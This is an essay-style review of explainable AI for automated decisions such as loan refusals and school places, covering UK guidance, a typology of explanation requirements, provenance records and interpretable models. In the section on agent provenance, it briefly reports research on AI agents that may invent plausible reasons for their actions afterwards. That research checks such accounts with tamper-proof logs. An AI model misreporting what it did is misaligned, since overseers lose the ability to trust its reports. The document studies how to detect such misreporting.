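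*Beyond Technocratic XAI* divides the design of an explanation into who needs it, what it should cover and how to deliver it. It groups recipients by their goals and knowledge instead of their job titles, since one person may have several roles. The explanation can be numerical, visual, textual or interactive. However, the options for what to explain are mostly familiar from the first view, such as local or global and model-specific or model-agnostic. In the paper's hospital example, a doctor needs to understand a patient's risk of readmission, and the process leads to a SHAP chart. The paper notes that choosing the doctor as the recipient can leave the patient without an explanation.

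### Five questions about one refusal

The loan case shows why a recipient's role is not enough to settle the answer.

| Who asks | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | Why did the bank refuse me instead of approving me? | The score was 715 and the threshold 750. Without the late payments, the score would have been 756. |
| Alex | Whose late payments are these? | The lender's original record, and the electoral-register match that linked it to Alex |
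| Alex | Why is the threshold 750? | The bank's lending policy and its evidence on how often people with lower scores fail to repay |
| Alex | What should I do before applying again? | How the score is likely to change as the late payments get older, and whether a smaller loan is possible |
| The credit officer | Has anything changed since October? | A new credit report to compare with the old one |

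Alex asks four of these questions, and a good answer to one would be a poor answer to the others. A technique for explaining the model could help with the first question and perhaps part of the fourth, but the other answers depend on records, policies and people.

### Questions nobody asks, and answers that please

Alex can ask about the matching step only after learning that it exists. Someone who assumes that the payments on file are their own may ask how to improve the score and never find the mistake. Miller notes that people often leave the foil of their question unstated, and that software may have to infer it, for instance by comparing the case with a normal one. If the software guesses wrong, it will answer a different question.

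Some people won't ask at all. *Are Explanations Always Important?* includes interviews with 21 users of low-cost interactive systems, who tended to think that viewing an explanation would take more effort than it was worth. Loan applicants may be more willing to make the effort, because a refused loan matters more than most of what such systems do. A list of possible questions would also help them, but only if its designers had thought of the right ones.

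The answers carry a different risk, because people sometimes prefer a simple explanation to a more likely one. Miller describes experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people chose whether one disease or several separate diseases explained a patient's symptoms. Many still preferred the single disease when given figures showing that the combination was more likely, although the figures weakened this preference. Miller even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better if the aim is to win someone's trust.

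A bank that wants fewer complaints has a reason to follow that advice, and language models make this easier. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that the explanations these models write on request tend to be more plausible than faithful. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* raises the same concern about loan refusals, where well-written text can make a decision look more accountable than it is.

Supporters of the second view can reply that leaving out irrelevant causes is different from inventing causes. They can require every answer to be true and then choose among the true answers by relevance. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the recipient's question, and it doesn't help with questions that nobody asks. A duty on the bank to disclose where its records came from, without being asked, would better protect an applicant who has never heard of the matching step.

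## The third view: classify explanations by the duty they serve

Many duties of this kind already exist, and supporters of the third view start from them. The bank works out which explanations it owes applicants before anyone applies, and must then provide them whether or not Alex asks.

### Why start from duties

Lawmakers tend to write these duties in broad terms. Data protection law, for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An engineer can't build a system from that phrase alone. Tsakalakis and colleagues narrow it to, for instance, telling people whether a particular piece of data contributed to the decision. This is an explanation requirement, which states what an organisation must explain, to whom, when and with what minimum content. Engineers can build a system to meet it, and auditors can check whether the system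 does.

Under the first two views, an organisation has no obvious point at which it has explained enough. An engineer can always compute another attribution, and Alex can always ask another question. The third view gives the organisation a finite list of requirements. Even if the bank would rather say nothing, it has reasons to meet them, because it could otherwise face fines and lawsuits. *Explaining decisions made with AI summary*, a short guide from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, lists reputational damage and public disengagement as further risks.

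Duties also apply to decisions, so they cover the whole pipeline, including where a record came from, who reviewed the case and how to appeal. Several duties often call for the same information, so a bank that classifies its duties can write one explanation to satisfy them all.

Tsakalakis and colleagues conclude from their pilots that complexity does not justify an organisation's refusal to explain how it processes data. The pilots support this conclusion for the records and rules in a pipeline, but less well for the scoring model, because the pilot records did not capture its weights.

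### Six types in the UK guidance

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote joint guidance to help organisations explain AI decisions. One part of it, *What goes into an explanation?*, sets out six types of explanation. Each can cover the process, meaning how the organisation designed and runs the system, or the outcome of a particular decision. Applied to the bank, they look like this:

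| Type | About the process | About Alex's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the bank chose a model that it can explain | Which factors lowered the score, in everyday language |
| Responsibility | Who developed the system and who manages it | Whom to contact for a human review, and what happens next |
| Data | How the developers collected and checked the training data | Which records the bank used, and where they came from |
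| Fairness | How the bank looked for bias and reduced it | Whether similar applicants got the same result |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system was in tests | Whether the system ran reliably on this application |
| Impact | How the bank considered the effects on applicants and society | What the refusal means for Alex, and what might have changed it |

The bank doesn't have to give Alex all six. It chooses and combines them according to the decision and the audience. The list covers Alex's question about whose late payments were on the file, which IBM's question bank did not.

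An impact explanation is most useful before a decision. Safety and performance explanations are limited because, as the ICO acknowledges, an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual. Alex can learn how often the model was right in tests but not whether it was right this time. The ICO's guidance also mistakenly presents maximising precision as a way to reduce false negatives, which could mislead a bank. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, so maximising it reduces false positives.

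For fairness, the ICO suggests checking whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision. Like the counterfactuals for the law students, this test can reveal discrimination but cannot rule it out. If the model used postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, changing only the ethnicity on Alex's file would leave the score at 715. The bank would therefore also need to look for hidden proxies, as the ICO separately advises designers to do.

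The guidance gives explanations purposes that are in some tension. The ICO describes their primary aim as justifying a result to the person affected. It lists challenging a decision as a purpose of every type except impact, but it lists trust or reassurance as a purpose of four types: data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A bank could satisfy much of the list with statements that make Alex less inclined to challenge the refusal.

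The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* still included all six types in July 2026, after the recent changes in UK law. SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) reported that the ICO and the Institute issued the guidance in May 2020. After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, the ICO added a notice to the main page saying that the guidance was under review and might change.

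The guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code, but the regulator has had a duty to prepare one since 12 May 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and Arnold & Porter expect it in 2027. The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September 2026 with the same powers. Its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published that November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft guidance from March 2026 warns organisations against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

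### Nine dimensions of a requirement

A bank that has chosen a "data explanation" still has to decide when to give it, what to include and what to keep confidential. The typology of Tsakalakis and colleagues has nine dimensions for settling these details.

Two of them record why the organisation owes the explanation. The *source* is primary if the requirement comes from law, secondary if it comes from official guidance or standards, and tertiary if it comes from the organisation's own policies. A primary requirement can be explicit, like the rule that English school admission authorities must give reasons when they refuse a place. It can also be implicit. For example, organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with data protection law, and explanations are one way to do so. *Criticality* is either mandatory or recommended.

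Three dimensions determine when the explanation appears. *Timing* is whether the explanation comes before or after the event it describes. *Autonomy* is whether the organisation explains unprompted (proactive) or waits for a request (reactive). The *trigger* is the event that prompts the explanation, which can be an action such as a customer's request, a processing step such as collecting data, or a decision.

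*Content* has three parts. Sensitivity records whether the explanation includes personal data, and whether that data directly identifies someone. An organisation can sometimes use general values, such as an age bracket instead of an age. Confidentiality separates explanations that outsiders may see from those restricted to staff. Minimum content lists what the explanation must include, which varies so much between requirements that Tsakalakis and colleagues do not try to generalise.

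The *intended recipient* may be outside or inside the organisation. Outsiders include regulators, other third parties, the data subject (the person whose data the organisation uses) and the decision addressee (the person who receives the decision). Alex is both data subject and decision addressee. Insiders may be administrators, business analysts, auditors, data engineers or legal engineers (who turn duties into requirements).

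*Scope* is local if the content depends on the case and universal if it is the same every time. This differs from the distinction between local and global explanations of a model. The contact details of the Office of the Schools Adjudicator, which hears objections about admissions, are a universal explanation in the typology because every parent would receive the same details, but they explain nothing about any model. The admission criteria of the schools that one family chose are a local explanation, although each school applies its criteria to every child. An organisation can use the typology's distinction to identify which passages it can write once and reuse.

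The last dimension is the *explainability goal*, or what the explanation should help its recipient do. Eight goals concern understanding, and ten concern taking action, which Tsakalakis and colleagues call intervenability.

| Understandability goals | Intervenability goals |
|---|---|
| Performance: how well the system works | Data access: see the input data |
| Accountability: whether and how the system's owner is in control | Contestability: challenge an output |
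| Accuracy: whether the input data is correct | Data erasure: have data deleted |
| Consequences: how the processing affects the recipient | Behaviour modification: change how the system behaves |
| Data minimisation: how the organisation limited the data to what it needed | Human intervention: have a person review the case |
| Fairness: how the organisation reduced bias and discrimination | Data portability: move data to another organisation |
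| Overall transparency: the main steps of the process | Data rectification: correct the data |
| Justification: the reasons for the output | Additional information: find out more about the system |
| | Restriction: limit the use of the data or system |
| | Scrutability: flag errors |

Among these labels, "accuracy" refers only to the input data, and "performance" covers the quality of the system's results. "Behaviour modification" means changing the system, whereas the ICO's "changing behaviour" means that Alex might behave differently.

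The goals also distinguish requirements less well than the length of the list suggests. Tsakalakis and colleagues derive twelve requirements for the data subject from data protection law and the ICO's guidance on it. They assign contestability to all twelve and fairness to eleven. A legal engineer using only those two labels could hardly tell the requirements apart and would have to rely on the minimum content.

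### Two requirements from the loan case

The refusal creates several requirements, and the table classifies two of them. The source, minimum content, goals and recipients come from Tsakalakis and colleagues. The other entries apply their definitions to Alex's case.

| Dimension | Reasons for the decision | Verification of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Primary (implicit) and secondary | Secondary |
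| Timing | After the decision | After the decision |
| Autonomy | Proactive | Proactive, if the bank produces it for every refusal |
| Trigger | The decision | The decision |
| Content | The criteria behind the decision; includes personal data; Alex may see it | The data, its sources, the model's rules and the audit trail; includes personal data; restricted to staff |
| Scope | Local | Local |
| Explainability goal | Justification and fairness; contestability | Performance and accountability; scrutability |
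| Intended recipient | Data subject | Administrator and auditor |
| Criticality | Mandatory | Recommended |

The two requirements have the same timing, trigger and scope, so the bank can meet both from the records of one decision. They differ in who receives the explanation and what that person should be able to do with it. Alex should be able to challenge the refusal, and the auditor to find any error in it.

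A choice on one dimension can determine the choice on another. For instance, an action by the recipient usually triggers a reactive explanation. This makes the typology less elegant than a set of independent scales, but it leaves a legal engineer with fewer decisions to make.

### What Alex reads and what the bank's staff read

Tsakalakis and colleagues wrote sample texts for the loan case with their industry partners. Some are for applicants to read before the bank decides. One says the bank uses their name, date of birth and addresses for matching, to make sure the data relates to them. Alex would know about the matching step without having to ask. Another has sliders that let applicants change their income, existing credit or time living in the UK and see how the projected loan changes.

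After the refusal, the texts for Alex and for the staff diverge:

| Subject | Text for Alex | Text for bank staff |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Negative credit history | A score below the acceptance threshold of 750 |
| Payment records | Three late payments, with record numbers | Two late payments and one missed payment, with record numbers and the credit report they came from |
| Data and matching | The application form and the agency's credit score, with a link to the personal data used | Matching with electoral-register data received in January 2021; a credit report and score from October 2020 |
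| Grounds for refusal | The loan would harm the borrower's finances | The threshold for this product, the bank's duty to lend responsibly, and equality law |
| Alternatives | None given | A loan of up to £10,000, which the bank rejected because the amount differed too much from the request |
| Review | An email address, and an invitation to send new evidence | The date of the review and the staff number of the officer who confirmed the refusal |

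Alex's text is short and clear, and it identifies the exact records to check. In another sample, an applicant sends new evidence about two late payments, and the bank offers a loan in response. These texts could be a great help to someone whose file contained a mistake.

They would be less helpful to someone whose file was correct. Alex does not learn the score or the threshold, so cannot tell whether the application narrowly failed. Alex also does not learn that a score of 715 could have supported a loan of up to £10,000, which might be the most useful fact in the file. Tsakalakis and colleagues cite 2018 ICO guidance under which the minimum content for an affected person includes the alternatives the organisation considered and why it rejected them, but in the loan case they give that information only to staff.

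The two explanations describe record 70553 differently: Alex's text calls it a late payment, and the staff's text calls it a missed payment. If Alex had paid late and could prove it, Alex's text would give no reason to object, even though the bank's internal account recorded something worse. The case is invented and the discrepancy may be only a slip, but a real bank would need to check that its explanations agree.

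The model's weights are a harder case because Tsakalakis and colleagues include the key weights among the twelve requirements for the data subject, but also use a scoring model's weights as their example of restricted content. A company could cite either passage. They accept that explanations for applicants would probably need to include the weights. They also set a demanding test, which Alex's text fails: an explanation meant to support a challenge should enable the person to assess whether the decision was lawful.

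A group of European data protection regulators had suggested telling applicants that lenders regularly test their scoring methods for fairness. Tsakalakis and colleagues left this assurance out because an applicant could not check it. Yet their text for staff states, without evidence, that the decision took account of the characteristics protected by equality law, and an auditor would have as much reason to doubt that claim.

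### A school place

The second case involves Chris, a child in Southampton whose parents apply to three primary schools. The city council offers him a place at Oakwood Primary, their second choice, instead of Bassett Green Primary, their first. Because the process is only partly automated, the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. The council must still give the parents reasons under the School Admissions Code, which admission authorities in England must follow.

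The typology works here, even without a model to explain, because it starts from that duty. The sample letter lists Bassett Green's five criteria and shows that Chris met only the last, which gives priority to children who live closest. Chris ranked 33rd under that criterion, and the last child offered a place ranked 18th. The letter then explains how to appeal. The council's admissions team also asked for a passage, not required by the Code, telling parents that Chris would stay on Bassett Green's waiting list if they accepted Oakwood.

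The letter includes enough figures for parents to check, whereas one that cited only high demand would have given them nothing to question. It gives Bassett Green's published number of places as 175, but the numbers admitted under the five criteria (15, 17, 30, 105 and 18) add up to 185. In a real letter, a parent who noticed this could ask whether the school had admitted ten extra children or the council had made a mistake.

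### How much explanation is enough

A requirement sets a minimum, and the organisation still has to decide how far to go beyond it. Too little detail gives people no basis for confidence, and too much can overwhelm them. Beaudouin and colleagues propose three steps for finding the right amount. The organisation first examines the context, including who will receive the explanation, how people use the system, how much harm it could do and what the law requires. It then looks at the available technical tools, and finally chooses a set of global and local explanations, taking their costs into account.

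They show why context matters with the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist, and would have no time to use a detailed record of how the car made its decisions. An engineer who later investigates a crash needs that record, because the driver's warning would not be enough to find the fault.

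Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost, including the cost of creating and storing logs of decisions. They consider explanations socially useful only when the total benefits to society exceed the total costs. This test is compatible with the third view. A bank cannot ignore a legal duty because it is expensive, but Beaudouin and colleagues point out that the law often requires explanations in principle without specifying the details, which leaves room to weigh costs and benefits when choosing the form and level of detail.

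The bank pays for the logs, but Alex receives much of the benefit. So a bank that counted only its own costs and benefits would probably explain less than Beaudouin and colleagues' test would recommend. Legal duties can correct for this, which is another reason to start with them.

Céline Castets-Renard offers a simpler rule in work on predictive policing that Tsakalakis and colleagues cite. If a decision has no impact on an individual, a general public explanation is enough. If the impact is moderate, the authority should explain on request, and if it is high, the authority should send an explanation with every decision. Refusing someone a loan or a school place would arguably count as high impact.

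### The legal engineer

Tsakalakis and colleagues assign the work of translating duties into requirements to a legal engineer, who needs a legal background and a solid understanding of technology, but not necessarily a technical degree. The legal engineer first gathers the duties from the legal and compliance staff, learns how the organisation interprets the main legal concepts, and drafts preliminary requirements. They then join the engineering team and revise the requirements as the engineers build and test the software. Tsakalakis and colleagues recommend that the legal engineer report to a data governance officer whose role is more than advisory.

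The work requires much judgement, even in small matters. Tsakalakis and colleagues, for example, classify the passage about the waiting list as a secondary requirement, but their own definitions seem to make it tertiary, because the council's team chose to add it. They accept that such requirements can be "opinionated". They also say that mapping duties to requirements is a manual process that no one can fully automate, particularly when it starts from legislation.

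The legal engineer also works for the organisation that owes the explanation, whose interests may differ from the recipient's. The project's partners wanted explanations to educate and empower people, but they also wanted to protect trade secrets and increase engagement with their services. A legal engineer who reads every vague duty narrowly could produce a complete set of requirements and still leave Alex knowing very little.

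### What the pilots tested

Tsakalakis and colleagues tested the typology in two small pilots, one for each case. They wanted to know whether they could break broad duties into parts that software could process, and whether the resulting explanations were useful. They answered the first question fairly convincingly by building working software that produced explanations for both cases.

The evidence on usefulness is much weaker. The team held two focus groups, one with Experian UK, a credit reference agency, and one with Southampton City Council's school admissions team. All the participants agreed that the new explanations went further than their existing ones and would improve understanding, because they were more detailed or better suited to their recipients. But the participants were staff who produced explanations or answered enquiries, and no refused applicants or disappointed parents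 took part. The industry partners who brought the participants together had also helped to write the explanations. The participants compared the new explanations with their own current practice, which may have been a low standard.

The focus groups' questions covered understanding and action, but the reported improvement is only in understanding. No one tested at scale whether people like Alex could use the texts to find an error or win a review, although contestability was a goal of every requirement for the data subject. Tsakalakis and colleagues say the typology still needs a comprehensive evaluation, including in other sectors. When the EU adopted its AI Act, they showed on paper that the typology could also classify some of the Act's duties, but acknowledge that much of that work remains.

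Even a correct mapping can leave part of a duty unmet. Tsakalakis and colleagues give the example of records kept to show that data is accurate. These records are likely to focus on whether anyone has corrupted or altered the data. People also have a right to see their data so that they can check whether the organisation is using it lawfully, but the records may not help them do that.

The law can change as well. The loan texts are based on Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced with four new articles from 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A bank that had adopted the typology would need its legal engineer to check every affected requirement against the new articles by hand.

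## How a system is built to produce the explanations it owes

Huynh and colleagues divide the work of providing explanations into three phases. In requirement analysis, legal and business experts list every explanation the organisation owes. In technical design, data engineers build the software that produces those explanations. In validation, people who work with the application judge whether the explanations suit their recipients and serve their intended purposes.

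The technical design consists of four tasks: recording how each decision came about, writing queries that extract the relevant facts, writing plans that turn those facts into sentences, and setting up a separate service that does all this on request. In the step-by-step guide from PLEAD, the research project behind the method, business analysts choose the cases and legal experts set the minimum content of each explanation before this work begins. The engineers also need a sample text for each explanation.

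Huynh and colleagues adapt six principles from privacy by design. For the bank, they would mean:

- Proactive: the bank records how it reaches each decision at the time, instead of investigating after a complaint.
- By default: the bank can explain every decision, and applicants don't have to do anything to make that possible.
- Embedded: explaining is one of the lending system's functions, not an add-on.
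- End to end: the records cover all the flows of data, from collection to deletion.
- Visible and transparent: everyone with a stake gets an explanation that meets their needs, and auditors can check the explanations themselves.
- User-centred: explanations help applicants understand a decision and act on it.

### Recording where a decision came from

Suppose the bank has to tell Alex the key data behind the refusal, and the legal engineer has written this sample sentence: "Your credit score was impacted by late payment (70551), late payment (70552) and missed payment (70553)." The software can produce this sentence only if something connects those three payment records to the refusal.

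That connection is part of the decision's provenance, a record of the data, activities, people and organisations that contributed to it. To design the record, engineers find where the application holds each item of minimum content. They then work out which steps lead from those items to the decision, and who or what is responsible for each.

Huynh and colleagues used PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium that represents provenance as a graph. Its nodes are entities (such as a credit report), activities (such as an assessment) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). A simplified graph for Alex, with links named as in PROV, might look like this:

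| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | was derived from | The score of 715 |
| The score of 715 | was derived from | The credit report |
| The credit report | was derived from | Payment records 70551, 70552 and 70553 |
| The credit report | was attributed to | The credit reference agency |
| The refusal | was generated by | The automated assessment |
| The automated assessment | used | The score and Alex's application form |
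| The automated assessment | was associated with | The bank's decision software |
| The bank's decision software | acted on behalf of | The bank |

The links run backwards from results to sources, so a program can start at the refusal and reach the payment records in three steps. The bank would need a fuller graph, with the matching step and the electoral-register data it used, to answer Alex's question about whose late payments these were.

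In the system described in Moreau, Batlajery and colleagues' *A Templating System to Generate Provenance*, a designer draws the provenance graph once with placeholders, and the application logs the values that fill them for each applicant. The engineers then try the templates on sample decisions to check that the graph contains everything the explanations need.

### From the record to a sentence

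The complete graph would overwhelm Alex, so for each explanation the engineers write a query that picks out the relevant part. The query for the sample sentence works as follows:

1. Start at the decision.
2. Follow the "was derived from" links backwards through any number of steps.
3. Keep only the entities marked as credit records.
4. Collect them in a list.

For Alex, it returns the three payment records. Huynh and colleagues extended an existing query engine for this purpose because a standard language such as SPARQL returns only the two ends of a path, and they also wanted the data stored on the links, such as the time an activity used a record.

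The engineers then write what Huynh and colleagues call an explanation plan, a sentence laid out as a grammatical tree with gaps. This one specifies the verb "impact" in the past tense and passive voice, the noun "credit score", a possessive that depends on the reader, and a list joined by "and". The program fills the list by looking up each record's type in a dictionary, which supplies "late payment" or "missed payment", and adding the record's number. SimpleNLG, an open-source library, turns the completed tree into a grammatical sentence.

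The dictionary also holds a profile for each audience. With the applicant's profile, the sentence begins "Your credit score". If Alex phones the bank, the customer support profile changes "your" to "their", and the employee reads about the same three records. A shared plan could also have prevented the two loan texts from describing record 70553 differently.

The research team's demonstration website, Open Provenance, lets visitors switch a refusal letter between the second and third person. A table below the letter lists an identifier for each of the eleven passages and a legal requirement for nine of them. The two without a requirement include the list of payment records, arguably the most useful passage for someone checking a file.

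Another letter on Open Provenance, addressed to an invented applicant, gives their score as 724 and the threshold as 739. The letter that Tsakalakis and colleagues wrote for Alex left out both figures. The software can evidently include them, so leaving them out was a choice about content rather than a technical limit.

### A separate service

The last technical task is to set up the Explanation Assistant, a service that runs alongside the lending system. The service stores the logged values that the lending system sends it for every decision. It builds the graph, runs the query and completes the sentence only when someone needs an explanation and the lending system requests one.

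This separation lets different teams maintain the two systems. If a regulator requires a new explanation, the engineers can add a query and a plan without changing the lending system, provided the log already contains the necessary data. If it doesn't, the bank can start logging that data but may be unable to explain its past decisions.

The engineers test the service on sample data and pass the results on for validation. As in the pilots of the typology, only staff took part. The eight people from the credit reference agency and the four from the school admissions team were "overwhelmingly positive" about how useful the explanations were.

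### What a provenance record leaves out

The word "impacted" overstates what the query can establish. The query finds credit records that fed into the decision, but doesn't test whether the score would have been different without them. Even if the scoring model gave no weight to missed payments, the sentence would still list one. One of Huynh and colleagues' examples names the applicant's salary alongside a late payment, and the reader can't tell whether the salary raised or lowered the score. The record shows the model's inputs and output, but not why its weights produced that output.

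Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledged this limit in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (2020), a paper from an earlier three-month project with the ICO. They could show that a pipeline had received certain data, but not that the data had influenced the decision. The project's loan demonstrator, also on Open Provenance, shows how confusing this can be. When asked what data the company considered, it gives a list that includes the applicant's job title, address and number of mortgage accounts. When asked what data the company excluded, it names those three items and four others from the same list. Presumably both answers are correct in a sense, because the company received the data and dropped it before running the model, but an applicant would reasonably think that one of them was wrong.

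The reasons for a human's decision can be missing from the record too. In one case from the 2020 project, the model estimated a 35% chance that a borrower would fail to repay and recommended approval. The company approved loans automatically only when that chance was 20% or less, so the case went to a simulated loan officer, who refused it. The record identifies the officer, the documents and the review policy, but gives no reason for departing from the recommendation. Huynh and colleagues also could not say how a program might detect whether a human's involvement was meaningful.

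The demonstrator supported eight of the thirteen categories of explanation that they identified. They left out the three on fairness and bias because people disagree on how to define those terms. The other two, on monitoring and on processes such as choosing a threshold, required records of human work outside the pipeline. The bank could therefore answer Alex's question about why the threshold is 750 only if the people who chose it had written down their reasons.

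The missing account of the model is easier to add. Huynh and colleagues suggest storing the results of techniques such as LIME or SHAP in the graph, so that a query could select the inputs with the largest attributions. The service could also produce a counterfactual by rerunning the decision with altered inputs and comparing the two records. These additions would inherit the weaknesses of the techniques, including SHAP's dependence on the choice of baseline.

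### Two hours per sentence

Huynh and colleagues measured the resources that the technical design required in two cases, credit card applications and school places. The credit reference agency and the education authority could not share personal data, so the team simulated both decision processes with invented applicants, guided by technical advice and anonymised data from the two organisations.

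| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates (average records in each) | 11 (5.8) | 7 (7.7) |
| Queries (average joins and filters in each) | 11 (7.6) | 4 (16.3) |
| Explanation plans (average grammatical elements in each) | 22 (25.3) | 11 (24.1) |
| Audience profiles | 2 | 2 |
| Dictionary terms | 16 | 10 |
| Person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
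| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The headline figure of two hours per sentence comes from the school case, where 12 sentences took an estimated 3.2 person-days of 7.5 hours each. The team based this estimate on the dates of the first and last changes to the files and the share of working time that each of three engineers gave the project (50%, 25% and 5%), rather than timing the work directly. The credit card case came first, and its total includes some of the time spent building the service.

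Huynh and colleagues call two hours an upper bound, because the engineers had only simple command-line tools. The figure is probably too low for a bank starting from scratch, because it leaves out the time needed to do the legal analysis, build the service, connect it to a real lending system and validate it. The engineers were also three of the paper's authors, so they knew the method unusually well.

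The evidence on reuse is more encouraging. The service needed no further development for the school case. The engineers copied the two audience profiles from the credit card case and mainly had to change "borrower" to "guardian" and "the bank" to "the school". Many queries served several sentences, with 11 queries supporting 22 plans in the credit card case and four or five (Huynh and colleagues give both numbers) supporting 11 in the school case.

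On 13 occasions the engineers had to return to an earlier task and revise their work, for instance because a sentence needed data that no template recorded. A bank would want to find such gaps before it began making decisions about real applicants.

### Fixed sentences or a language model

Huynh and colleagues decided against having a language model write to Alex from the record, because explanations required by law must be precise, serve a specific purpose and not mislead, whereas generative AI can produce false or biased statements. Tsakalakis and colleagues made the same choice in 2024, describing such techniques as imprecise and probabilistic.

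Fixed sentences have weaknesses. The loan demonstrator describes a credit reference as "provides by" an agency, a mistake a current language model would be unlikely to make. A model could also answer unplanned follow-up questions and adjust its vocabulary to the reader.

Fixed plans don't guarantee that a letter makes sense, either. In the letter about the score of 724, the system screened the application on 21 January 2025, but the payment records behind the score are dated 24 January. The data is invented, and the dates are probably a side effect of how the demonstrator creates it, but the software still put an impossible sequence of events into a letter because nothing in the plan compares the dates. A language model instructed to look for inconsistencies might well have detected the error.

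The better argument for fixed plans is that they are easier to check. A lawyer can approve a plan once and know what kind of statement every letter will contain. If a model writes each letter, a person or program has to check each one. Suppose a bank sends 100,000 refusals a year and the model misstates a fact in one letter in a thousand. A hundred people a year would receive a false account of a decision about them, and most would have no way of knowing. A mistake in a fixed plan could reach far more people, but it would be easier to find and correct because it would be the same every time.

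In 2026 a bank can combine language models with fixed templates. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run tests, could draft the templates, queries and plans for engineers to check before release. This could save much of the two hours per sentence, and applicants would still receive only approved wording. A model could also interpret a follow-up question from Alex and choose which query to run, while the wording of the answer would come from a fixed plan. For legally required letters, this combination seems preferable to letting a model write freely, even though today's models write much better than those available when Huynh and colleagues made their choice.

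### Records for AI agents

The loan pipeline follows a known set of steps, so engineers can prepare its templates in advance. An AI agent, a language model that calls tools and uses the results to choose its next step, may take different steps each time. If an agent handled the bank's applications, it might order a second credit report for Alex but not for the next applicant. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant, points out that the record has to follow the agent's choices instead of a plan fixed beforehand.

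*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard with nodes for the agent, each tool it runs, each call to a language model, and the prompt and response. A programmer marks each tool with a line of code, and a wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. These nodes are in the same graph as the ordinary data and software steps, so one query can trace a result back through a prompt to the original input.

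Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model explores printing options, a program scores them and an agent chooses one. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through the rest of the object. With the graph, an engineer can trace a faulty choice back to the sensor data and forward to the layers it affected. The live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development, so Souza and colleagues used a workflow that imitated the planned one. They demonstrated queries but did not measure how accurate or useful the answers were.

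*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) comes closer to Huynh and colleagues' method because it uses fixed queries for particular questions. A "why" query lists the agent's actions in order. A "why not" query finds blocked actions and the policy that blocked each one, such as a ban on network commands. An "impact" query finds other actions that used the same file, although an action can use an edited file without being affected by the edit. The queries were fast in 15 runs of one small programming task, where the typical query took between 13 and 31 milliseconds. Aryan and Ekaputra have not yet tested whether the answers are accurate or help developers.

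Such queries depend on knowing what the log will contain. *K-Dense BYOK* cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent's record should include, so a bank that changed its agent software might have to rewrite its queries. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance, and few systems that report protecting their records against tampering. *K-Dense BYOK* describes one form of protection, a log to which the software can only add lines. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) calls for records that cover an agent's whole lifecycle, because problems can arise from how its parts interact over time even if each part passes its own audit.

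An agent's reasons are harder to record than its actions. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that investigates database failures. In one run it checks a component because it is working through every layer of the system, and in another because it has recognised an error code. The tool calls are identical, so a log of actions cannot show which reason the agent had. Vispute and Kadam therefore have the agent record its intention, observation and conclusion at each step.

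They accept that the agent may invent plausible reasons afterwards. As a partial check, separate programs log its tool requests, commands and file changes where the agent cannot alter them. Another program then compares these logs with the agent's own account. If the agent reports searching the Montreal region but searched Ashburn, the comparison exposes the error. The comparison cannot show why the agent chose either region, just as the loan record cannot show why the model's weights produced 715.

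Even an accurate account of what influenced an agent may not justify what it did. Wang and colleagues separate influence from justification in their graphs, because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. If an agent refused Alex after reading another person's payment record, the bank could use a complete log to trace the refusal to that record, whatever reasons the agent had given.

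## The fourth view: use models that people can read directly

Provenance records can show that three late or missed payments went into Alex's score, but not how the scoring model weighed them. Supporters of the first view would fill this gap with a post-hoc technique such as SHAP. Supporters of the fourth would replace the scoring model with one whose calculation people can follow, so nobody needs a separate explanation.

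### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for using models that people can read directly. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that approximates the black box. If the approximation were perfect, the organisation could use it instead of the original, so if the organisation still needs the original, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the two models agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is.

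An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different factors. Many models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, an imitation that used race could predict such a model's outputs fairly well. An explanation based on that imitation would falsely give a defendant's race as the reason for the prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

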